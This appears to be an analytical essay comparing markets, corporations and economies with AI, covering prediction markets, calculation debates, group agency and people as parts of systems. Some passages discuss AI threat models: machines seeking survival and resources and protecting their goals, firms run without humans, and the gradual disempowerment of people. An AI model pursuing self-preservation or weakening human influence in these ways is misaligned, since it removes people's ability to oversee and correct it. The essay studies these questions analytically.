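Suppose Ann and Ben have $60 each. Ann thinks the event has a probability of 0.8 and Ben thinks 0.4, so the price is 60 cents a share. Ann spends half her money, $30, on 50 shares. Ben spends a third of his, $20, on 50 shares against the event at 40 cents each. If the event happens, Ann's shares pay $50 and Ben's pay nothing. Ann then has $80 and Ben has $40, or two thirds and one third of the total.

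Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same numbers. Suppose an observer initially considers Ann and Ben equally likely to be right. Ann gave the event twice the probability that Ben did, so if it happens, the observer should consider her twice as likely to be right, which again means two thirds and one third. If the event doesn't happen, Ann ends up with $30 and Ben with $90, and Bayes' rule gives the same split, one quarter and three quarters. The next time they bet on the same kind of event, the price will be about 0.67 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although neither has changed their beliefs.

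Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 traders, each with a fixed, randomly chosen belief between 0 and 1 about the probability of an event. The price followed the event's observed frequency very closely. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the richest traders were those who put its probability at about two thirds.

They also proved a limit on how much worse the market can forecast than its best trader, which is a much higher standard than the average trader. They scored each forecast by its log loss, ln(1/q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a trader's total loss is lower than the market's, the difference equals the logarithm of the factor by which the trader's wealth has grown. A trader who starts with 1% of the money can multiply it by at most 100, because nobody can end up with more than all of it. The market's total loss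 can therefore exceed this trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, no matter how many rounds they play. Over a thousand rounds, that is less than 0.005 per round.

The same accounting shows that a market of this kind can come very close to its best trader but can never beat them over the whole series. The traders' shares of wealth always add up to one, so they cannot all shrink, and any trader whose share hasn't shrunk has forecast at least as well as the market. The market would therefore fail Li and colleagues' test, which requires a group to outperform its best member. It is still very useful, because nobody knows in advance who the best trader will be. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports-forecasting contest in which a simple average of all the predictions beat 99.7% of the participants.

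The guarantee depends on traders following the Kelly rule, and real traders don't follow it exactly. Someone with excellent forecasts who bets everything each time will eventually lose everything, and the price will no longer reflect what they know. When the simulated traders were more cautious and bet only a fifth of what the rule recommends, recent events affected the price too much, and it kept fluctuating after the true frequency had become clear.

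### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek wrote his article as part of a long dispute over whether socialist planners could do without markets. That dispute was also the first real one over whether a machine could replace the market.

Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's mentor, had started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people under socialism could still trade consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes. But the state would own all the mines, machines and factories, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Mises asked how such a state would decide whether to build a railway. The line would save some labour and coal but use up iron, machines and other labour. Without prices, officials would have no common unit for comparing these, so they could only guess whether the line was worth building. Mises conceded that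 an economy that never changed could manage without this calculation, but no real economy is like that.

Other economists had already shown how to write the conditions for the right prices as a system of simultaneous equations, which a planner could in principle solve. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In 1936, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that planners find the prices by trial and error instead. They would announce some prices, raise the price of anything that ran short, lower the price of anything that piled up, and repeat until supply matched demand. This would imitate a market, except that officials would adjust the prices rather than buyers and sellers.

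Thirty years later, Lange thought that computers had settled the matter. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* quotes his 1967 essay as saying that planners could now put the equations on a computer and "obtain the solution in less than a second". He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". But Lange also admitted in the essay that some economic problems were too complex for any computer, and that the market had the greater capacity for these. He still thought markets were poor guides to long-term investment, because prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes.

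Lange was probably too optimistic about the arithmetic. As Sunder notes, Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that raising and lowering prices as Lange proposed may never bring even a simple economy to equilibrium. Computing equilibrium prices directly can also be intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish. Game theorists face the same difficulty with Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has at least one, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. Computer scientists have proved similar results about equilibrium prices in several standard models of an economy.

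The difficulty of computing equilibria is a problem for admirers of the market as well as for planners. An economy is a physical process, and if it reliably found equilibria that no computer could find, people could use it to solve other very hard mathematical problems. More likely, real economies don't reach equilibrium and people trade at prices that are good enough. The hardness results concern the worst cases, so typical economies may be easier. The random traders had a much simpler task because they traded one good at a time.

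Hayek's 1945 objection has held up better than the one about solving equations. A computer needs data from people like the cannery's manager, who may not know which parts of their knowledge are relevant. They may also have reasons to lie. A factory manager who wants an easy target will understate what the factory can produce. Sunder cites a 1972 proof by Leonid Hurwicz that people can gain by misreporting what they want in the kind of procedure Lange proposed. Faster computers don't help with either problem. Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to build a computer system to help run the economy in the early 1970s, but the coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn much from it.

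A far more capable AI would change the dispute, but perhaps not in the way Lange expected. To replace the price system, it would need to know about the idle machine and the half-empty ship as well as be very good at mathematics. Hayek argued that nobody could send such knowledge to a central office as statistics, but he did not consider a planner that could watch the machines and ships for itself.

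### Where prices mislead

Prices can be badly wrong. The Nasdaq index, which contains many American technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, although what those companies could produce changed far less. In a bubble like the one before this crash, many people buy shares to resell them, so they care less about what a company will earn than about what the next buyer will pay, and the price comes to reflect traders' guesses about each other.

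Ann and Ben's market is less exposed to this because every bet ends on a set date with a known result. Shares have no date when their true value is revealed, so a trader who correctly bets that a share is overpriced can run out of money while the price is still rising. The trader's wealth then moves to people who misjudged the share.

Prices leave out externalities and some things that people value but nobody trades. Although Mises strongly favored calculation with money, he gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The builder's accounts can include the lost income from tourists but not the lost beauty.

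### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

A bubble seems to show that markets can be stupid, but it depends on what one expects of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for his warnings about superintelligence, uses a standard that a price can meet even if it later turns out to be wrong. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, defines two properties. Both are relative to an observer and to a domain, or area of activity:

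- A system is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong.
- A system is instrumentally efficient if the observer can't think of a strategy that would serve the system's own goals better than the one it uses.

A superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if people could predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could presumably predict this too and correct it. The closest thing to this epistemic efficiency today is the short-run price of heavily traded shares. Arbital gives the example of someone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large American companies over a month, and we can be confident that they are mistaken. The crash of 2000 is compatible with this, because many people had said that technology shares were too expensive, but very few could say when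 they would fall. It is less clear that prices are efficient over several years. A price that no person can beat might also still contain errors that a better forecaster, such as an AI, could predict.

Chess programs are instrumentally efficient relative to ordinary players. If a program makes a move that looks like a blunder, an amateur should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Markets don't have this kind of efficiency. Suppose someone offered $100 million to have a well-traded market design a thorium reactor. Nobody knows how to set up the trading so that the design would be at least as good as any an onlooker could suggest. A market could price several designs, and those prices might help someone choose, but engineers would still have to draw up the designs and somebody would have to decide which one to build.

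Economies do produce reactors, because the prospect of profit leads firms to design them, but Yudkowsky argues that firms have neither kind of efficiency. A company's share price often jumps when the company fires its chief executive or abandons a bad policy. In many such cases, investors had recognised the mistake for years, but it persisted because they couldn't make money by correcting it. A large, predictable error in share prices that lasted for years would be much more surprising than an obvious mistake by a large company. If firms were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best reactor design that any human could imagine just by writing a good contract.

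Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that a firm isn't efficient just because its share price is. Prediction markets can combine many people's forecasts about events that will soon be settled, but there is no known way to combine many people's strategic skill into a strategy that none of them could improve. Very few companies use internal prediction markets, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

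A critic commenting on the first of these pages argues that this is the wrong threshold, because a system can be dangerous or valuable long before it is smarter than people in every way, and reaching that point changes little about the problem of making it safe. The critic also thinks that people reason better about AI if they imagine an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human. A respondent in the same discussion concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defends it as a way to distinguish future superintelligences from much weaker things like companies.

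The critic seems right that a system can be dangerous without being efficient, since a badly run company can still poison a river. But the definition weakens the reassuring version of the comparison, which needs markets to be superintelligent in the sense that people fear. Markets may be better than anyone at short-run pricing, but they don't choose strategies. Firms do, and outsiders can often see better strategies than the ones firms choose.

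The modelling version is less affected. Yudkowsky's argument also appears, almost word for word, in a comment on the AI Impacts article about organisations. The reply accepts that firms are not instrumentally efficient compared with the best human institutions, and that they are probably nowhere near as dangerous as a superintelligence could be. But efficiency is relative, so an institution could become efficient relative to its founders without being efficient relative to everyone. If some founders tried to limit an institution that later outgrew them in this way, the record would be useful evidence about controlling AI. The reply gives no example.

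## Whether a firm or an economy has aims of its own

Instrumental efficiency compares what a system does with the best way to reach its own goals, so it applies only to systems that have goals. The version of the comparison that accuses companies or markets of having the wrong goals also assumes that they have goals. Most fear of AI likewise concerns a machine that pursues some goal and resists anyone who tries to stop it. There is a much stronger case that firms have goals than that markets do.

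### When a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a leading account of group agency. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet:

- It has beliefs, or at least internal states that represent how things are.
- It has goals, or states that represent how it would like things to be.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs.

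A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks that many firms, courts, churches and states meet them too. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as something that wants profit and has beliefs about its customers. List argues that if they cannot explain the behaviour without this assumption, we have provisional grounds to believe that the firm really is an agent, much as we believe in gravity because physicists need it for their explanations.

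The pedestrians on a street fail this test, because assuming the crowd has a wish of its own wouldn't help anyone predict what they do. List thinks workers on strike fail it too, because the strikers' own aims explain what they do together. Markets seem to fail it the way the pedestrians do. The aims of the cannery and the solder maker explain the price of tin, and assuming the tin market has its own aim would add nothing to the explanation.

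### The board that contradicts itself

A group can have sensible members and still fail to hold consistent beliefs. Suppose a company's three directors agree that it should build a factory only if demand will grow (P) and the bank will lend (Q). They vote as follows:

| | P: demand will grow | Q: the bank will lend | P and Q: build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
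| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but one majority accepts P, another accepts Q, and a third rejects "P and Q". If the board's beliefs are whatever most directors believe, the board contradicts itself, and a manager could use the minutes to justify either building the factory or not building it.

The board needs a procedure to avoid this. If it votes only on P and Q and accepts whatever follows, it builds a factory that two of the three directors oppose. If it votes only on whether to build, it rejects the factory but has no agreed reason. If the chair decides everything, the company's beliefs are just the chair's. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that if a voting rule treats all members alike and settles each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition, some combination of opinions will make the group inconsistent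 or leave it undecided.

A board that votes on P and Q separately can therefore reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, which is a good reason to distinguish the board's view from its members' views. But a director can also manipulate such a vote. Director B opposes the factory and could stop it by voting against P as well, despite believing that demand will grow. The minutes would then record a belief that most directors do not hold, and B's private aim would explain that result better than any aim of the company.

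### Kuipers's case for corporate agents

Kuipers starts from an AI textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A corporation gathers information, has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in its employees' heads and habits. It reasons partly through fixed business processes and partly through employees' proposals, which colleagues check against the company's goals before anyone acts.

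Kuipers accepts that a tiny company may be indistinguishable from its founder. As evidence that a large one is different, he cites Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. One could object that some managers simply defeated another in a power struggle. Kuipers agrees that they did, but he sees office politics as the way a company reaches decisions, and compares it to neurons that excite and inhibit one another until one signal wins. In his slides, he calls people "essential, but replaceable" parts and notes that Apple took Jobs back in 1997 and carried on after his death in 2011.

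The example is good evidence that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but weaker evidence that it had a goal beyond those of the people running it. Kuipers himself doesn't think a corporation is conscious, and he denies that it has a conscience or imagination apart from its members'.

### Managers, satisficing and consistency

The most familiar objection is that managers have their own interests. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for the company out of fear of personal legal liability. If a company gained from the murder of a rival's chief executive, much of the gain would go to shareholders, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. A single AI would take the risk and receive the benefit itself.

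Firms also often search only until they find an acceptable option, rather than the best one. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A firm that aims for a 10% return and gets it may stop looking for ways to earn 12%. It still has a goal by List's standard, but it behaves very differently from a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible.

A more technical objection concerns utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent that has one always picks the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number if the results are uncertain. Mathematicians have proved that an agent behaves as if it had such a function when its choices meet certain consistency conditions. Groups can easily violate these. Suppose three directors rank three sites for an office:

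- Director A: Leeds, York, Hull
- Director B: York, Hull, Leeds
- Director C: Hull, Leeds, York

Two of the three prefer Leeds to York, two prefer York to Hull, and two prefer Hull to Leeds. A company based in Hull might pay to move to York, then to Leeds, then back to Hull, and end up with less money than it started with.

Arbital concludes that corporations don't meet the conditions, but adds that people don't either. The objection therefore doesn't show that firms lack aims, unless we want to say that people lack them too. But it does mean we can't simply infer from "this company wants profit" that it will do whatever brings the most profit.

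### Why an economy doesn't shop like one person

Economists often simplify an economy by assuming that one "representative" shopper chooses all of its purchases. If this assumption were generally valid, one could infer the economy's preferences from its behaviour.

Suppose a village has two inhabitants, a baker with 20 loaves and a winemaker with 20 bottles, who trade with a nearby town at the town's prices. The baker always consumes two loaves with each bottle, and the winemaker always consumes two bottles with each loaf. The table gives their consumption at two sets of prices:

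| Town prices | Baker | Winemaker | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf $2, bottle $1 | 16 loaves, 8 bottles | 5 loaves, 10 bottles | 21 loaves, 18 bottles |
| Loaf $1, bottle $2 | 10 loaves, 5 bottles | 8 loaves, 16 bottles | 18 loaves, 21 bottles |

At the first prices, the baker's bread is worth $40. Two loaves and a bottle cost $5, so the baker can afford eight such sets. The other figures follow in the same way. The village spends $60 in both cases.

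When bread was expensive, the village chose 21 loaves and 18 bottles, though it could have had 18 loaves and 21 bottles for $57. When wine was expensive, it chose 18 loaves and 21 bottles, though it could have had 21 loaves and 18 bottles for $57. No single shopper with stable preferences would do this. Neither villager's tastes changed. The village bought more bread when bread was expensive because the high price made the baker richer, and the baker likes bread.

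In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how far this problem goes. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from sensible individuals to the whole economy:

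- Excess demand changes without sudden jumps as prices change.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.
- What people want to buy is worth exactly as much as what they have to sell.

Almost any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some population of sensible shoppers. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) traces this result to the older question of whether any set of preferences would explain an individual shopper's purchases. The purchases of a whole economy may not fit any set of preferences.

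Even a representative shopper whose choices match everyone's combined purchases can misrepresent what those people want. Kirman describes a 1984 numerical example by Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another, while both of the people it represents prefer the second. Someone who inferred this economy's aims from its behaviour would get an aim that everyone in it opposed.

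The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it does. An economy would behave like one shopper if, for example, everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions at every level of income. Real economies may come closer to this than the village does. But the theorem still refutes the argument that an economy must have a goal because everyone in it has one.

### Markets that nobody can exploit

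John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that a financial market doesn't necessarily have a utility function just because nobody can exploit it. This is an objection to another argument for market goals, which holds that if easy money is hard to make in a market, its choices may be consistent enough to give it a utility function.

He imagines a two-person committee that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has. Nobody can charge it for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with. But it doesn't rank either pizza above the other, and it isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent committee would swap for a small payment.

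A market resembles this committee because traders can refuse any deal that would make them worse off. Wentworth adds that a market's choices depend on who holds the wealth, and outsiders can't tell from prices who that is. In Ann and Ben's betting market, for example, the price moved as money passed between them, even though their beliefs stayed the same.

Wentworth later withdrew part of his claim after a debate with the AI researcher Nate Soares. Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, describes two offers to a market whose traders are called Alice and Bob:

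1. Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Alice refuses.
2. Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Bob refuses.

If they had accepted both offers, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have broken even. Alice could then have given Bob a pepper, leaving both better off. Soares argues that sufficiently clever traders would find some way to do this.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell accept the point. They argue that traders would sign contracts in advance to give up some of their vetoes, using random draws so that each trader gains on average. Once no such gains are left, the group behaves as if it had one utility function. The argument assumes that the traders expect the same offers and can agree on how to share the gains. Wentworth and Lorell also challenge economists who deny that markets have a representative agent, arguing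 that someone should then be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

It would probably be very hard to give the world economy a single utility function by contract, because billions of people would have to agree, including people who aren't born yet. A small group of firms that trade with each other every day might come much closer. On this argument, whether a market has one utility function depends on how cheaply its members can make and enforce contracts, so the answer could differ from market to market.

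### What an economy does maximise

There is still a sense in which an economy optimises. The economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that the equilibrium of an ideal competitive economy is also the solution to a maximisation problem. In the abstract, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reproduces, he calls the thing it maximises a social welfare function. It has the form:

W = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ, with αᵢ = 1/λᵢ

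- Uᵢ is the utility of person i.
- λᵢ is the additional utility that person i would get from one more dollar.
- αᵢ is the weight that person i receives in the sum.

A planner who uses these weights would leave the market's outcome alone. An extra dollar raises person i's utility by λᵢ, which the planner multiplies by 1/λᵢ, so the dollar counts as 1 whoever receives it. The planner therefore sees no benefit in moving a dollar's worth of goods from one person to another.

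An extra dollar usually means less to a rich person, so the rich get larger weights. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to wealth, a person with $1 million counts a thousand times as much as one with $1,000. Brad DeLong's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (Equitable Growth, 2003) explains the same result. One of its characters assumes that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the square of wealth. In the passage Econlib (2009) quotes, Bill Gates then counts about 400 million times as much as the other character, a professor, which implies that Gates is 20,000 times as rich.

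This is a goal in a much weaker sense than the kind people fear in an AI. An AI built to maximise paperclips would keep that goal after losing half its factories, whereas the weights in the market's sum come from the equilibrium itself and change whenever wealth does. In the village, expensive bread raises the baker's weight and expensive wine raises the winemaker's, so the market maximises a different sum in each case. If a government redistributed all the land, the former owners would probably fight it, but the market would then settle on an outcome that maximised yet another sum.

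### Externalities and climate change

The result holds only if nobody is powerful enough to set prices, people know what they are buying, and there are no externalities. Suppose a power station saves $10 by burning an extra tonne of coal, and the smoke does $15 of damage to farms nearby. If the farmers paid the owner $12 not to burn it, everyone would be better off. But organising the payment among thousands of farmers is too hard, so the station burns the coal. The outcome doesn't maximise any sum that gives everyone a positive weight, however large the owner's weight is.

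Climate change is the same problem on a much larger scale. Carbon dioxide from one chimney spreads around the world and keeps warming it for centuries. Many of the people it harms are poor, and many aren't born yet and cannot bid for anything. A tax or permit price on carbon can make people account for this harm in their decisions, but the right price depends on how much weight each person's losses get.

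*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) compares two ways of weighting people's welfare in RICE, a model that links the economies of the world's regions to the climate. Economists usually run RICE with Negishi weights, which Lang likens to "one dollar, one vote". The alternative weights each person's welfare equally, which is closer to one person, one vote. Neither version allows rich countries to send money to poor ones.

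Equal weights raised the best carbon price for 2025 by about 15% when the whole world had a single price. When prices could differ between regions, rich regions paid more and poor ones less, and total emissions over time were 21% lower than with Negishi weights. The single price rose mainly because of Africa, which suffers the most from additional warming and has the fastest population growth. The best uniform price for Africa was more than twice the best one for the United States. Lang also shows that equal weights could in theory lower the carbon price, depending on where the damage occurs and who pays to cut emissions.

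Stanton (2009), in *Negishi Welfare Weights*, objects that these weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions, which the models would otherwise recommend equalizing. This objection applies even to a perfectly functioning market. The lack of a carbon price is a failure even by the market's wealth-weighted standard, and it is probably the larger problem.

An economy can warm the planet without anyone wanting it to. Climate change gives the accusing version strong evidence that an economy can do enormous harm, but weak evidence that it has a harmful goal.

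### Whether selection can stand in for a goal

In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms may not need a goal if competition eliminates those that fail to act as if they had one. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who later met those still driving might think they had planned their route well. Similarly, surviving firms may look like skilled profit-seekers even if many were just lucky. But Alchian thought survival required only positive profits, not maximum profits, so competition may leave many mediocre firms in business.

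Yudkowsky argued in "No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices" (2007) that people expect too much from this kind of selection. Natural selection could build an eye because organisms copy their genes very accurately, which lets small improvements accumulate over many generations. Companies have nothing comparable to DNA. Former employees who start a new firm may take some habits with them, but they copy the old firm loosely, and only a few generations of firms pass in a few decades.

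Selection can still sort firms by a simple trait without any copying. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One grows by 8% a year because it reinvests its earnings, while the other grows by 3%. After 50 years, the first will account for about 91% of their combined size, even if nobody planned this.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, builds a thought experiment on this kind of sorting. He writes the retained earnings of all firms together as:

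RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output, wL is the wage bill, iK is what firms pay to the households that own capital, δK is wear and tear, and g is taxes minus subsidies. Firms that retain more of their output can grow faster. Pueyo considers how selection would change each term if technology were nearly unlimited and governments hardly interfered. Wages would fall to subsistence, or to zero if machines replaced workers. Payments to owners would also fall towards zero, because firms that nobody owns, or that other firms own, would outgrow firms that pay dividends. Selection would favour growth even though no programmer chose it as a goal, and the rich would lose out along with everyone else.

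Pueyo's mechanism seems sound, but it assumes conditions very far from today's. Many large companies pay out much of their profit in dividends and share buybacks because their shareholders want the money and can replace the directors. Selection for retained earnings evidently hasn't overcome this pressure. It would be less constrained if people gave up their roles as owners, managers and workers. Even then, selection would act on each firm separately, and rival firms that all seek growth would not form a single agent with a plan.

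### Survival, resources and profit

AI researchers expect a machine with almost any goal to try to survive, acquire resources and protect the goal from change, because all three help it achieve that goal. Kuipers attributes a survival drive to corporations for a different reason: those without one tend to disappear. He points out that a company is in danger if too many shareholders cash out, so it has to persuade them to stay invested.

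The evidence that companies aim to survive is mixed. Arbital observes that corporations sometimes act as if they want to survive and sometimes as if their executives are too lazy to compete. Kuipers also cites a 1986 Delaware ruling that once the sale of a company is inevitable, its board must get the highest price for the shareholders, which puts their money ahead of the company's independence. An AI might also accept its own destruction if this served its goal, so the ruling is compatible with a company whose goal is shareholder wealth, but harder to reconcile with one whose goal is to survive.

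Companies also change what they do. Nokia started as a paper mill and later sold rubber boots and mobile phones. If such a company has a lasting goal, it is presumably profit, but profit is much less definite than a number of paperclips, because it depends on whether one counts this quarter or the next thirty years. As Kuipers reads American law, directors may consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. A company that owns coastal property could spend heavily on fighting climate change to protect its profits, while another lobbies against carbon taxes for the same reason.

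Making a profit also depends on people in a way that making paperclips doesn't. A company needs customers, and its owners want money mostly for what it can buy. Companies can still behave terribly, as tobacco companies have. But Arbital notes that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips, and that companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once.

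This protection could weaken. Kuipers imagines a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. The software running it might treat profit as a fixed target, and the company would have no people with other aims.

### Nick Land's view of capitalism

The British philosopher Nick Land has gone furthest in treating capitalism as an agent. In essays since the 1990s, he has argued that capitalism and artificial intelligence are a single process. Markets reward better machines, better machines extend the reach of markets, and each round leaves less for people to decide. He thinks humans are only a temporary means for this process, and unlike most critics of capitalism, he doesn't want to stop it. His view doesn't require a board, a utility function or a representative shopper, so the results about firms and markets don't refute it. It could also explain Rundgren's complaint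 that nobody chose growth and nobody seems able to end it. But a process can reinforce itself without having an aim. A forest fire spreads faster because it dries out the trees ahead of it, and we can predict its path without assuming it has a purpose. When a new tax drives factories abroad, Land might see capital finding a way around an obstacle, but the owners' wish to pay less tax explains the move just as well. His case would be stronger if capitalism got around obstacles in ways that the aims of owners, customers and officials could not explain.

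## People as parts: the mechanical Turk comparison

Like Nick Land, writers who compare companies or economies with AI often treat people as parts of a larger machine. A common image is the Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to think because it had a person inside. The image matters for safety because people are awkward parts. They eat, get tired, object to orders, quit and vote, and these traits may be much of the reason companies and states are tolerable to live with. If so, replacing people with machines would remove an unplanned protection.

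### The automaton and the marketplace

Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court, built the original Mechanical Turk in 1770. A life-sized figure in Ottoman dress sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors one after another to show the clockwork. A strong chess player hid inside on a sliding seat, moved away from each door as it opened, and worked the figure's arm during the game. The machine toured for decades and beat Napoleon.

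Amazon borrowed the name for a website where people do small tasks that are difficult for computers. According to Lilly Irani, a researcher who helped build a tool for the site's workers, it began as a way to find the many duplicate product pages in Amazon's catalogue, after the company's engineers had given up on finding them with AI. Amazon instead paid people a small sum for each product they checked from their own computers. It later opened the system to other businesses, and its chief executive called it "human-as-a-service". A program can send a task to the site and get an answer back, much as if another program had done the work.

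Employers on the site rarely train or supervise anyone. According to Irani, they often give several workers the same question and treat the majority's answer as correct. Employers can refuse to pay for work they don't like and still keep it. Someone who hires 10,000 people for a few hours cannot discuss each complaint, so employers use software to decide who gets paid and who sees the next task.

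### Goetz's corporations

Goetz's post *The UFAI among us* starts from the same idea. He had been thinking about AI designs that would use people as components, like Amazon's Mechanical Turk but with more varied roles. He asks whether readers would fear such an AI less, and whether it would be less likely to develop goals far from those of its members. He then says that readers probably already belong to one, because corporations fit the description.

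He doesn't think corporations are well designed. They pass orders down a hierarchy easily but are bad at passing information up, and even worse at combining many employees' faint hints into a conclusion. In this respect they remind him of the AI of the 1970s. They also can't rewrite their employees' values, a problem that an ordinary AI may not have with its components.

Goetz thinks corporations have come to value much the same things as people: loyalty, alliances, status, resources, independence and power. He infers that these values are a predictable response to competition at a certain level of intelligence, whatever the competitor is made of. The ethics people develop for corporations might then be a good guide to the values other AIs will start with.

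Goetz argues that corporations don't simply inherit their values from the people who run them. In Goetz's example, an Apple employee called Joe wants more money for himself and thinks that giving to Amnesty International is more ethical than giving to Apple. If Joe were imposing his values on the company, it would give money to him and to Amnesty. Instead, Apple tries to make money for itself. The value "more money for me" seems to have passed from Joe to the company, but "me" now refers to the company. Joe would not have chosen that change, so Goetz concludes that Joe didn't make it.

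Commenters found problems with this argument. One said that some people see executive pay in America as evidence that managers do redirect companies to their own benefit. Another pointed out that money for Apple means money for its shareholders, who may be counting on it for their retirement. A third argued that people build companies to make money because they want money themselves, and that a company whose founders wanted cheese would pursue cheese.

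These replies seem enough to explain why Apple pursues profit. Joe doesn't have to pass on any values if Apple pays him to work for its owners. Goetz's example does show that a company can pursue something few of its employees care about, but this is a weaker claim than saying the company developed the aim by itself.

Others doubted that corporate values are very human. Companies don't seem to get bored, they merge despite supposedly valuing independence, and they rarely give each other money without expecting something in return. One commenter compared the support a parent company gives a spin-off to the runners that feed young strawberry plants, but such support is very different from compassion. Goetz adds that if corporations had acquired human-like values through competition, we should expect them to treat people the way people treat cattle.

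Several commenters asked why governments and religions shouldn't count as unfriendly AIs (UFAIs) too. One complained that people who use the label for corporations rarely extend it to organisations they prefer. Goetz admitted choosing "UFAI" more for emotional impact than accuracy. Another commenter suggested comparing a company that is 90% human and 10% machine with one that is 10% human and 90% machine. Somebody replied that his own company had 300 people and 2,500 computers, and asked whether that made it 90% machine. The proportion of people to machines matters less than which decisions the people still make and whether the company could do without them.

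### The Chinese room and the nation of China

Philosophers had already asked whether a system can understand something that none of its parts understands. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, because the man follows one and still doesn't understand Chinese.

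Many critics replied that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. His critics can say that the memorised program would be a second mind in the same head, so asking the man wouldn't show whether that mind understands Chinese, and the two sides have never agreed.

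In Ned Block's 1978 version, the people of China, then about a billion, each do the job of one brain cell. They send and receive signals by radio, and together they control an artificial body that behaves like a person. Block doubted that this system would have any experiences.

Both philosophers assume that the system performs well. The room answers the questions and the body behaves normally, whether or not either has a mind. So neither case counts against the claim that an organisation can do what no member understands. A real example is Gaspard de Prony's project in the 1790s to calculate enormous mathematical tables for the French government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and dozens of others, many of them reportedly former hairdressers, only added and subtracted.

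The thought experiments leave out how long the computation would take. A large language model may perform about a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. One person doing one operation a second would need more than 30,000 years. A billion people could in principle finish in about 17 minutes, but only if nobody made a mistake or had to wait for anyone else. In practice, an organisation of people can't run every program that a computer can.

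Searle's man also can't object to a message, because he can't read it. If the answer he copies out is an order to shoot prisoners, he will pass it on just as he would a weather report. A person inside a system can act as a check only on what they understand, and dividing work into small steps tends to reduce how much they understand. An Amazon worker who labels aerial photographs may not know whether the customer is planning bus routes or air strikes.

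### How human parts could keep a system aligned

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of this protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep economies, cultures and states serving them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, by being needed. A state that depends on taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep most of its people alive, reasonably healthy and at least grudgingly cooperative, even if its rulers don't care about them. They think this implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

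Amazon's service shows how weak this protection can be even when every part is human. The workers get tired, complain and leave, but Irani found that this has little effect on a system that treats them as interchangeable. Employers may use complaints as data for improving the software that sorts workers. Workers can resist only by quitting, which changes little when thousands of others can do the same task. Being human gives people bargaining power only if they are hard to replace or can act together.

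### Slavery and genocide

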